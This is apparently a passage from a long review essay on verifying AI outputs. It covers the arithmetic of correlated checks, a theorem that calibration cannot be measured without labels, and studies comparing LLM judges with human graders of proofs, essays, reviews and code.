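Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and a check accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 665 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 70% to 91.7%. If a second check has the same error rates but its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 632 right answers and 12 wrong ones pass both checks, and the share rises to 98.1%. Together, the two checks reject about 68 right answers. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts the same 725 answers and the share stays at 91.7%.

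With independent checks, each one multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the same factor, here 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75. Han takes this rule, which Hidayet Aksu calls the Odds Law, and works out what happens without independence. In Han's theory, every wrong answer has its own chance of passing a check:

odds after k checks = starting odds × average of bᵏ ÷ average of aᵏ

Here a is the chance that a check passes a particular wrong answer, and b is the chance that it passes a particular right one. If a is the same for all wrong answers and b is the same for all right ones, the formula reduces to the Odds Law.

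Now suppose that 60 of the 300 wrong answers are deceptive. Each check passes a deceptive answer with a probability of 80% and any other wrong answer with a probability of 5%. The first check still passes 60 wrong answers, but 48 of them are deceptive. The second check therefore catches only 21 of these 60, or 35%, whereas the first caught 80% of the 300. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are right.

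| Number of checks | Unrelated mistakes | Some deceptive errors | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 95.1% | 91.7% |

Han shows how large an error can result from assuming that the checks' mistakes are unrelated. In his example, half of the answers are right before checking, a check passes 30% of wrong answers on average and never rejects a right one, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of accepted answers are right, while the Odds Law predicts 99.8%. After ten checks, 98.2% are right, while the law predicts 99.9994%, which understates the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000.

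Some errors may pass every check. If 30 of the 300 wrong answers do, then even unlimited checks that never rejected a right answer would leave 700 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers could not exceed 95.9%. Gutiérrez derives a matching limit for groups of AI critics that repair the errors they find. The error rate can't fall below the share of outputs whose errors no critic can detect, which is 3% here, and adding critics of the same kind doesn't lower that limit.

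It is also hard to tell whether such a ceiling exists. In a simulation, Han compared errors that always passed with errors that passed 97% of the time. Reliability would never rise above about 91% in the first case but would eventually approach 100% in the second. The two cases looked almost the same with five verdicts on each error and became easy to tell apart only with 50.

Too many checks can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Each additional check rejects some right answers, and if it mostly catches errors that earlier checks would have caught anyway, it may reject a larger share of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are right peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty. Han suggests that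 a system can avoid the problem by producing new answers until one passes. This guarantees that there is something to return, but it doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right.

Han recommends making the checks less alike by using a different family of models, a different source of evidence or an external tool. He acknowledges that his theory supports this advice only roughly, because it treats all checks as interchangeable. The arithmetic above shows why the advice makes sense and how people could remain useful even after the forecast had come true. Suppose a person who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of right answers reviews the 725 answers that passed the model's first check. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, about 599 right answers and 24 wrong ones remain, so 96.1% of the accepted answers are right. A second check by the model achieves only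 94.2% when some errors are deceptive. The person is therefore the better second check despite being worse at judging unchecked answers, but also rejects more right answers than the model would.

Human raters lose their advantage if they fall for the same errors as the model, which is quite possible when the model learned those errors from people. Experiments are needed to measure how much the mistakes overlap in practice.

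### What confidence can't show without labels

Averaging and repeated checks can make a model more reliable, but they don't show how reliable it has become. Wang proves that there is no guaranteed way to determine this from the model's own signals. The theorem concerns calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its share of right answers. The gap is calculated separately for each group of answers with similar stated confidence, and larger groups count for more in the average.

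The proof compares two possible worlds in which the model behaves identically. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right in world A | Right in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 250 |
| 60% | 500 | 300 | 100 |

In world A the model is perfectly calibrated, and in world B it is 40 percentage points overconfident throughout. The worlds differ only in which answers are correct. The questions, the answers, the stated confidence and everything inside the model are the same. Any method that uses only this information, without labels, must therefore give the same estimate of overconfidence in both worlds. An estimate of 20 points is off by 20 in each, and any other estimate is off by more than 20 in at least one.

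Wang shows that the same holds for any gap, and that the unavoidable error is at least half the gap. Asking the model again, comparing several of its answers or looking at its internal workings doesn't help, because the results would be the same in either world. He states the theorem for a gap of 100 points, which makes the unavoidable error 50. A gap that large requires a model that is completely certain and always wrong, or one that has no confidence and is always right. The argument still holds at a stated confidence of 80%, but the gap can't exceed 80 points, so the unavoidable error falls to 40.

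The result is about the worst case, so it holds even if world B is unlikely, and a few labels can rule world B out. A random sample of 100 answers should contain about 75 right ones in world A and 35 in world B, a difference that is hard to mistake for chance. Detecting small gaps takes many labels, as the sample sizes above showed. Wang also points out that if the questions change, a monitor set up with old labels can't detect poor calibration on the new questions without new labels.

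A user could still pick out the better individual answers without knowing which world of the table is real, because in both worlds the answers with 90% confidence are right more often than those with 60%. This isn't guaranteed either, since the order could be reversed in a third world. But Wang's data suggest that choosing answers by confidence often works. For three models on the multiple-choice test MMLU, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95.

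His empirical evidence for the theorem is weaker, though the proof doesn't depend on it. He reports that confidence usually had no statistically significant relationship with the size of the calibration gap. But he calculated these correlations across groups of answers, and sometimes there were very few groups. One correlation of −0.50 has a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give, and with three points even a strong correlation would normally not be statistically significant. His data also include a model that got all 701 of its questions wrong on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so something probably went wrong in the scoring.

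The theorem doesn't apply to tasks that come with their own tests. For example, two matrices determine their product, so a proposed product C can't be correct in one possible world and wrong in another. Freivalds' test can therefore check C without labels. A model that worked only on such tasks could measure its own error rate to any desired precision, provided that it actually ran the tests and reported the results honestly.

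Wang extends the theorem to any separate judge model, however capable, that sees only the questions and answers. But some ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, have the same answer in every world worth considering, and a judge that knows the answer can supply the label itself. The theorem does establish that the judge can't use its own knowledge to verify that knowledge, so someone has to compare a sample of its verdicts with something outside it.

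A human rater who has only the question, the answer and an opinion can't rule out world B either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer human raters to models. It supports looking things up, running programs and waiting for outcomes, whether a person or a model does the checking. It also doesn't count against the grading reading of the forecast, because outperforming people doesn't require certification.

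Wang derives a much more pessimistic result for work with many steps. The number of labels needed for an audit can multiply with each step, and under his assumptions a chain of ten steps needs 1,024 times as many as a single step. This figure assumes the worst case, in which every step doubles the calibration gap's sensitivity to small changes in confidence, and Wang lists this assumption among the limitations. Auditing each step separately would avoid some of the extra labeling where the steps have their own tests.

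Wang's paper had probably not been peer reviewed when he posted it, because the preprint lists no journal or conference and Wang says he can release his software upon publication. This matters less than usual for the two-worlds proof, which is only a few lines long, so readers can verify it themselves. The claims about audit costs rest on longer proofs and deserve more caution until other specialists have examined them.

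### Gödel and Löb

People often cite two theorems when discussing whether a system can establish its own reliability. Both apply to formal systems that can express basic arithmetic and have a rule for identifying their axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if such a system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI system that reasoned only by formal proof would need a stronger system to justify trusting its own proofs, and the same question would then arise about the stronger system. Human mathematicians who work within a formal system face the same limits. Neither theorem limits how accurately a model can judge answers or estimate its error rate, and neither prevents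 a simple program from checking a particular proof line by line. The theorems also have little to do with most of the language model errors that matter, such as a wrong date or a missed diagnosis.

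## Studies of agreement between models and human raters

Researchers most often test a judge model by having the model and several people grade the same outputs. They compare how often the model agrees with a person with how often two people agree with each other. If the two rates are close, they usually conclude that the model could replace one of the people. This method takes relatively little work because researchers use the human verdicts as the standard and don't establish which outputs are right.

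Using AI models to judge answers became standard after 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published a study built on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) credits that study with showing that strong judge models can approximate people's preferences in general chat. Zheng's team also found that the models' verdicts depended on which answer came first and which was longer. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a test of judge models in seven languages, found that ten of twelve judges still favoured longer answers more often than people did.

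Preferences are a weak basis for the forecast because people can prefer a wrong answer. Later studies asked raters about more specific qualities, including accuracy, and used better statistics.

### Allowing for lucky agreement

Two raters who pass most of what they see will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

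Here two raters grade 100 answers and each passes 80 of them:

| | Second rater passes | Second rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| First rater rejects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose two raters each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 84. If they had chosen which answers to pass at random, both would have passed 64% of the answers (0.80 × 0.80) and both would have rejected 4% (0.20 × 0.20), for a chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If each rater had passed only 50 answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. A judge that passes everything agrees with either rater on 80 answers but gets a kappa of zero.

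Kappa can also reveal that a judge consistently scores too high or too low, which correlation does not detect. Han and colleagues at Nvidia describe a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low. Its scores rise and fall with the human scores, so the correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

One study tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to questions, many of them about technical or company documents. Three people graded each answer as wrong, partly right or right. The graders had degrees, relevant knowledge and experience of similar work, and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot, so they were much better qualified than the average crowdworker. Agreement between pairs of graders averaged a kappa of 0.801. The study put 27 models in its top tier, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score and a kappa no more than one standard deviation below that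 of the human pairs. Most of these models agreed with people slightly less than people agreed with each other. Only five had a kappa above 0.801, and the highest was 0.813.

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, ranked first for correlation, while a chat version of the much newer GPT-5 ranked 33rd. A model's agreement with the graders evidently depends on more than its general ability. GPT-5 may have applied the grading instructions badly or detected faults that the graders overlooked, and either would have lowered its score.

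All the graders, human and AI, were given the correct answer, so they only had to compare two texts. This is much easier than checking an answer without a reference. Mixtral 8x22B, the model with the highest kappa, had written some of the answers it graded, but it was given the correct answers for those too.

### Where there is something to check

How closely models match people depends heavily on what they are judging. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five models scored each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The criteria were "task quality" (whether the answer met requirements that a rater could verify), whether the language was acceptable, and whether the answer contained hallucinations (invented content). The table gives the average correlation between two judges' scores,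 where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Criterion | Two people | A model and a person | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 |

The models reached 88% of the level of agreement between people on task quality, but only 58% on language and 66% on hallucinations. The paper classes the last two as subjective. That seems right for language, but a person with enough time could usually look up whether an answer contains invented facts. The low figure for hallucinations therefore doesn't show that the models were worse at spotting them. People hardly agreed with each other about hallucinations either, so even a judge that spotted every one could not have matched all three raters.

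Mukherjee and colleagues also show how easily a study can make a model look better than people. An average of three raters is easier to match than one rater's score because it contains less noise. Comparing the models with that average raises their correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, which is above the 0.474 for two people. The models' lead disappears when they and the people are compared with the same target. Many claims that a model agrees with humans "more than humans agree with each other" need checking for this mistake.

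Training on human labels didn't close the gap. In a second dataset, on health advice, the team trained three open-weight models this way. The trained judges used a much wider range of scores, but their average correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.081 to about 0.13. The best variant, which also saw human-rated examples while judging, reached 0.184.

### Why agreement is not correctness

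When a verdict can only be "right" or "wrong", two judges agree if both are correct or both are mistaken. Let p be the person's error rate and q the model's. If their mistakes are unrelated, then:

agreement = (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq

When a model and a person each err on 10% of outputs, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. They also agree on 82% when one of them is perfect and the other errs on 18%, whichever one is perfect. An agreement figure alone therefore can't show which of the two is the better judge.

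If a second person has the same error rate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, that rate can be calculated from how often the two agree. The formula then gives the model's error rate.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs written by six models, mostly for problems from school mathematics competitions. Thirteen people graded the proofs as correct or incorrect. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, so they were experts rather than average raters. Two graders separately judged about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4%. If graders make errors independently and at the same rate p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives an error rate of about 5% for each grader.

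GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs in a single run and on 90.8% by majority vote over five runs. The formula converts these agreement rates into error rates of 6.3% and 4.6%. By this estimate, a majority vote of five GPT-5 runs is about as reliable as one Olympiad-level grader, which is roughly what Dekoninck and colleagues conclude.

A perfect judge would have matched the graders on about 95% of the proofs, because the graders were wrong about the other 5%. A judge could score much higher only by repeating their mistakes. This limit makes agreement with single raters a poor test of the forecast, since agreement ceases to reflect improvement just as the model becomes more accurate than the raters. Adding graders raises this limit. If three graders each err on 5% of proofs and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority verdict is wrong on 0.7%, and a perfect judge would match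 it 99.3% of the time.

The graders' 90.4% covers all the double-graded proofs in the collection, while GPT-5's 90.8% comes from 292 proofs that the team had set aside for testing. Of those 292, 36% were correct, compared with 43% in the whole collection. Dekoninck and colleagues think this difference matters little. The margin of error is a bigger problem, at 3.3 percentage points either way for GPT-5. Even if the graders' error rate were exactly 5%, GPT-5's could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

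Agreement was also lower on harder mathematics. On 560 proofs for problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, GPT-5's majority verdict matched the human one 84.0% of the time. That implies an error rate of 12% for GPT-5, if the graders were as reliable there as elsewhere.

### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

The calculation for the proofs assumed unrelated mistakes. Without that assumption, two judges still disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so:

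agreement = 1 − p − q + 2 × (share of outputs on which both are wrong)

For two graders who agree on 90.4% of proofs, each one's error rate works out at 4.8% plus the share that both get wrong. Some flaws in proofs are subtle, and two people with similar training may well overlook the same ones. If they do so in 5% of proofs, each grader's true error rate is 9.8%, nearly double the first estimate. GPT-5's could then be almost anything:

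| Assumption | Each grader's error rate | GPT-5's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes are unrelated | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Two graders are both wrong on 5% of proofs, and so are GPT-5 and a grader | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Two graders are both wrong on 5%, and GPT-5 avoids as many of a grader's mistakes as the figures allow | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| Two graders are both wrong on 5%, and GPT-5 repeats all of a grader's mistakes | 9.8% | 19.0% |

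Every row produces the same agreement figures, 90.4% between people and 90.8% between GPT-5 and a person. In the third row GPT-5 is far better than the experts, and in the last it is about half as reliable as they are. The last two rows are unlikely extremes, but the agreement figures don't exclude them.

GPT-5 and the graders may have made some of the same mistakes here, because the graders had help from another OpenAI model. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw a summary of possible faults written by o4-mini. The summary gave no verdict, and the graders said it made them faster and more accurate. But they may have been more likely to miss a fault that the summary left out, and GPT-5 may tend to miss the same faults as o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the graders' before and after the change, and found no significant difference.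 With only several hundred proofs from before the change, though, they could easily have missed a shift of two or three points, which is more than enough to matter when the gap between GPT-5 and the graders is less than half a point.

The project's coordinator reviewed the cases where two graders disagreed and found that most happened because one of them had overlooked a flaw. The graders' typical mistake was therefore to pass a bad proof. When GPT-5 rejects a proof that a grader passed, it has a fair chance of being right, but the rejection still lowers its agreement score. Having other experts settle those disputed proofs would be a better test of GPT-5 than thousands more comparisons with single graders.

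The project also included a small test in which four models graded their own proofs and one another's. Three of them matched the human verdicts least often on their own proofs. The lowest agreement rate, 76.9%, was for o3 grading its own proofs. The models may overlook the kinds of mistake they make themselves, but the flaws in o3's proofs may also have been harder for any judge to find.

### Cases where the choice of judge matters

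When no human verdict serves as the standard, researchers sometimes use a model to judge whether people or AI did better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 human reviews of 124 academic papers with matching reviews written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts. Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5, as the judge, ranked the AI review above the human one in all 134 pairs. Three former journal editors ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the comparisons were blind.

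Both the editors and GPT-5.5 favoured the AI, but the editors did so less consistently. If each editor ranked all ten pairs, 87% means that 26 of 30 rankings favoured the AI review, and in the other four an experienced editor preferred the human review while GPT-5.5 did not. Ten pairs is also a small sample. Even if editors would prefer the AI review in only 70% of all pairs, it would still win nine or ten out of ten about 15% of the time.

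The case shows why raw agreement needs correcting for chance. GPT-5.5 agreed with 87% of the editors' rankings, but its kappa with them is zero because it picked the AI review every time. A program that did the same without reading anything would have agreed just as often. These rankings therefore offer no evidence that GPT-5.5 can recognise when a human review is better.

Using an OpenAI model to judge Anthropic's reduces the risk of self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to overrate its own outputs, but the two models may still favor the same style. Musgrave objects in *The Machine Starts*, drawing partly on a critique by Claude, that the judges didn't see the reviewed papers. This problem is more serious because a judge that hasn't seen the paper can tell whether a criticism is clear and detailed, but often not whether it is true. In the study of reviews of papers from the Nature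 family of journals, scientists did assess whether each criticism was correct, and the best human reviewer was right more often than the AI reviewers. This is consistent with King and Worthington, because a review can be more useful overall while containing more false criticisms, but the false criticisms matter more for the forecast.

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons of human and AI reviews, which had opposing results. In a study of 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington's own result is somewhat more credible because they work with the service that supplied the human reviews, and King told Times Higher Education that they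 had expected to find a good case for keeping human reviewers.

### Essay marks and noisy markers

Two studies of university essays found that models and human markers often disagree. The larger one, led from Cambridge, tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reports that the models matched the markers on 63% of essays at Cambridge but only 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The models marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high, typically giving a few points less than a person who gave 75 and a few points more than a person who gave 50.

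In the smaller study, William Kay of Cardiff University and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays under four sets of instructions. Times Higher Education reports that ChatGPT's marks also clustered towards the middle, and that its averages were usually higher than the human ones. In one case the ChatGPT and human marks differed by 40 points out of 100. Both teams conclude that the models shouldn't replace human markers.

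If the human marks are noisy, even a perfect marker would produce part of the pull towards the middle. An essay usually gets a top mark partly because it is good and partly because the marker was a little generous. As a rough estimate, assume that true quality averages 62 with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that a marker's random errors have a standard deviation of 5. The average true quality of essays with a given mark then lies 72% of the way from 62 to that mark, because 8² ÷ (8² + 5²) = 0.72. Essays marked 75 would be worth about 71 on average, and those marked 50 about 53. A perfect marker would therefore mark the first group "a few points lower" and the second "a few points higher", which is the pattern the Cambridge study found.

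Alexandru Marcoci, who co-wrote the study, points out that the models were least accurate near the boundaries between degree classes, where accuracy matters most. But two human markers would also disagree most there, since a one-point difference can change the class.

Noise can't explain all of the disagreement. Random errors largely cancel out over 50 essays, so ChatGPT's higher averages show that it was more lenient than the markers, though not which standard was right. A gap of 40 points is far too large to be ordinary noise. The models in the Cambridge study also gave more marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complicated sentences. Good students may write longer essays, but if the models give longer essays higher marks than shorter ones of equal quality, they are clearly making an error.

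Marks from a second human marker who had not seen the first marks could separate the two explanations. If noise is the cause, the second marker's marks will show about the same pull towards the middle. If the models are the cause, the second marker's marks will be closer to the first marker's than the models' are. The match rates of 35% and 63% also need to be compared with how often two human markers put an essay in the same class. Kay's team warns that human markers vary a great deal, which might make it hard for any model to match them.

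### Agreement among models

Some developers avoid human labels by asking several models and trusting the verdict when they agree. But models trained on similar text in similar ways could easily agree on the same mistake. In the health-advice data of Mukherjee and colleagues, where judges picked the better of two answers, models had an average pairwise kappa of 0.445 with each other but only 0.128 with people. A developer who saw only the first figure would have trusted the verdicts far too much.

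Averaging several models helps most on criteria that can be checked. On task quality, the average of just two models matched the human reference better than another person did. On language and hallucinations, the team's extrapolation from its five judges suggests that even an unlimited number of models wouldn't reach the human level. Converted into correlations, the models' scores would level off at about 0.40 for language and 0.43 for hallucinations, compared with 0.43 and 0.44 for a person. These gaps are too small for an extrapolation from five models to settle whether models would really fall short.

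Mikhailov and colleagues found no benefit from having AI judges vote. Human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers, spending an average of 12 minutes on each pair, and chose the better answer or declared a tie on each of five criteria. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human verdict 68.8% of the time. A vote of the five best judges agreed 68.2% of the time, and a vote of all twelve 63.7%. Always giving the most common human verdict would have scored 66.0%, largely because people declared so many ties. On a measure that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones, nine of the twelve judges did better than that baseline and the three weakest did worse, but voting still did not beat Gemini.

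The judges' explanations are no more reliable. In the same study, models often wrote reasons that fully supported their verdict when people had reached a different one. A coherent explanation mostly shows that the model can defend its verdict, though it may reassure a user.

A model's agreement with itself has the same weakness. When Kay's team had ChatGPT mark the same essay again with the same instructions, it gave fairly similar marks, but they matched the human marks poorly. The proof-grading results allow a rough estimate of how often a model repeats its mistakes. GPT-5's implied error rate was 6.3% for a single run. If each run had made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote of five runs would have been wrong on only about 0.2% of proofs and would have matched the graders 94.7% of the time. It actually matched them 90.8% of the time, which implies an error rate of 4.6%. Voting therefore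 left most of the errors uncorrected, although the exact share depends on the assumptions about the graders. For GPT-4.1, a weaker model, voting slightly lowered the match, from 61.4% to 60.8%. Both figures are below the 64% that would have come from rejecting every proof.

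## Tests of models and people against a known answer

The agreement between GPT-5 and the Olympiad-level graders couldn't show which of them judged proofs better. That can be tested by comparing their judgments with a known answer, such as a count, a planted mistake or a ruling by several experts. Few studies have tested both people and models this way, and in most of those, the judges graded work they hadn't produced.

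### Estimating a worker's score from one page

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with crowdworkers on a task where the correct answer can be counted. They reused an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk typed out the text in hard-to-read images, ten images on each of ten pages. Other crowdworkers, acting as supervisors, saw how many images a worker got right on one randomly chosen page and estimated the worker's percentage over all ten pages. The supervisors also saw the average worker's score, 42.5%, and how widely scores varied. GPT-5-mini received the same information.

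One page is a noisy sample, partly because some pages had shorter time limits than others. A worker who got 80% on the page was probably a little lucky, so the best estimate lies somewhere between 80% and the average of 42.5%. An estimate that weighs the two correctly is called Bayesian, and no judge with the same information can do better on average. Rilke and Sliwka approximated it by fitting a straight line to the workers' page scores and true totals. GPT-5-mini's ratings almost coincide with that line. They follow the formula:

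rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage right on the page

A page score of 80% therefore gets a rating of about 62, and a page score of 30% gets about 36.

The crowdworkers were much less accurate than GPT-5-mini. When the rating had no consequences, the model's ratings were 8.9 points closer to the truth on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the page score exactly matched the overall score of the worker being rated, the fitted error was 12.9 points for a crowdworker and 4.0 for the model. Crowdworkers who knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus gave about 9.7 points more for the same page score. Mentioning the bonus to GPT-5-mini made no difference to its ratings, so its lead grew to 12.6 points.

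Without the bonus, the crowdworkers as a group were neither too generous nor too harsh. Their fitted line gives a worker with an average page a rating of about 43, which is almost exactly right. But their ratings were inconsistent. The page score and the bonus together explain only 27% of the variation in them, compared with 99% for the model, so averaging several supervisors' ratings would have removed much of the error. Applying the formula above with a calculator would also have matched the model. The study is good evidence that a model handles noisy numbers better than the average crowdworker, but it provides little evidence about judging a piece of writing.

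GPT-5-mini was too lenient when it had no objective standard to work from. Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies for 2024 and to give the lowest mark to the worst fifth. About 100 should have received that mark, but only one (0.2%) did, and only four did when the model rated them in groups of five. The correct mark for each chief executive is unknown, but marks that leave the bottom fifth almost empty can't all be right. Managers are similarly lenient when they rate their staff, and Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this from human-written text. The same instruction to sort people into fifths didn't lead to leniency on the typing task, presumably because the model had the average and the spread to work from.

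Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a self-check. GPT-5-mini wrote 540 job applications, each to one of five set quality levels, and a separate run of the model rated them without knowing the levels. On an ordinary five-point scale, it missed the intended level by an average of 0.75 when it rated applications one at a time and 0.51 when it rated them in groups of five. Giving every application the middle mark would have missed by about 1.2. The model again erred on the generous side, mostly giving a 2 or a 3 to applications written for the bottom level. The intended level is only a rough reference, because the model may have written a better application than it was told to. No people rated the applications.

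### School essays and biology answers

RAND, an American research organisation, tested how well non-experts grade written work. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) measured how far other judges' grades differed from expert grades, as a percentage of the grading scale.

| | School essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the work | Pupils in grades 6 to 12 | Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model |
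| Who set the reference | Two or three expert essay graders | Three biologists with doctorates |
| Non-expert raters | Three administrative assistants, 47 essays each | Three research assistants, all 48 answers each |
| Non-experts' average error | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1's average error | 13.4% | 12.0% |

The essay figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-4.1's 13.4% covers 235 essays and the assistants graded only 141 of them. Another table in the same report lists the assistants' error as 13.2%. On the 141 essays that both graded, GPT-4.1 led by 3.7 percentage points, or 3.0 after adjusting for differences between individual graders. Both leads are statistically significant, but the adjusted lead is less than a fifth of a mark on the six-mark scale.

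In biology, GPT-4.1 led by 5.3 points before the adjustment and 1.5 after it, and the adjusted lead is not statistically significant. In a regression of this kind, the adjusted figure probably compares the model with a single research assistant, whose error was 13.7%. If so, GPT-4.1 clearly beat the three assistants' average but did not clearly beat the assistant who did well. The unadjusted lead is more relevant because the forecast is about average raters. But three people are far too few to represent non-experts, and Dev and colleagues call the comparison a small, preliminary pilot.

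For each biology question, the experts had listed between 1 and 22 points that a good answer should contain, and the graders marked each point as present or absent. A person who knows little biology can often do that, and so can a model. The graders may also have had help from AI. The main text of the report mentions instructions that discouraged outside resources, but according to an appendix, the graders were neither encouraged to use AI tools nor discouraged from using them.

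GPT-4.1 beat the research assistants by far more on cost than on accuracy. A research assistant took five hours and cost $300 for 47 essays, while the model took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. But cheap models can also be inaccurate. With the same biology rubric, Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 26.3%, well above the research assistants'.

### Reviewing ChatGPT's code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early comparison with paid professionals, for which OpenAI trained "critic" models to find faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. The researchers trained the critics with human ratings of their criticisms, then tested them on inserted bugs and on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

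The AI critics caught more of the planted bugs than contractors paid to review the code did. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time, but a preference is weaker evidence than a count of bugs caught.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, so their higher catch rate alone doesn't make them better reviewers. Contractors working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that the people helped even though they caught fewer bugs by themselves. The critics and the models that wrote the code came from the same company, so this was close to a self-check, though the critics had special training for the task.

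Later studies found the opposite problem in ordinary judge models, which lack that training. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), cited in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), judges recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Models tend to find some faults when told to list them, but may let most through when asked for a verdict.

### University mathematics

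Gonzalez and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in advanced mathematics. They collected 272 late-undergraduate and early-graduate problems, and five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Where possible, two experts graded each proof and a third settled disagreements. Seven judge models then graded the same proofs with a rubric the experts had refined. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed small gaps in the explanation but no serious flaw.

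The table gives three of the judges. The two approximate figures follow from the others by arithmetic.

| Judge | All proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 3% |

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate, but only because more of its mistakes in passing wrong proofs and failing correct ones cancelled out. GPT-5.2 Pro judged individual proofs more accurately. It was right on about 82% of them, compared with the 67.7% it would have got by passing every proof. About one in six of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro passed was wrong.

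Some of the wrong proofs that the judges passed were near misses. The experts gave many proofs 0.75, meaning the argument was sound overall but had a gap, and a judge that gave such a proof 0.9 was counted as passing a wrong proof. The scale doesn't fully explain the judges' leniency, because they were still lenient when they could only answer pass or fail.

The judges' leniency varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, probably because they penalised missing steps that a specialist considers obvious. After allowing for the quality of the proofs, the judges showed almost no favouritism towards their own model family, with differences ranging from −0.014 to +0.033.

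The study doesn't show how well ordinary people would have judged these proofs. Most crowdworkers couldn't follow them, so a judge that passes 38% of the wrong ones might still beat crowdworkers easily, though it would be of little use to anyone who needs to know whether a proof is right.

### Olympiad proofs

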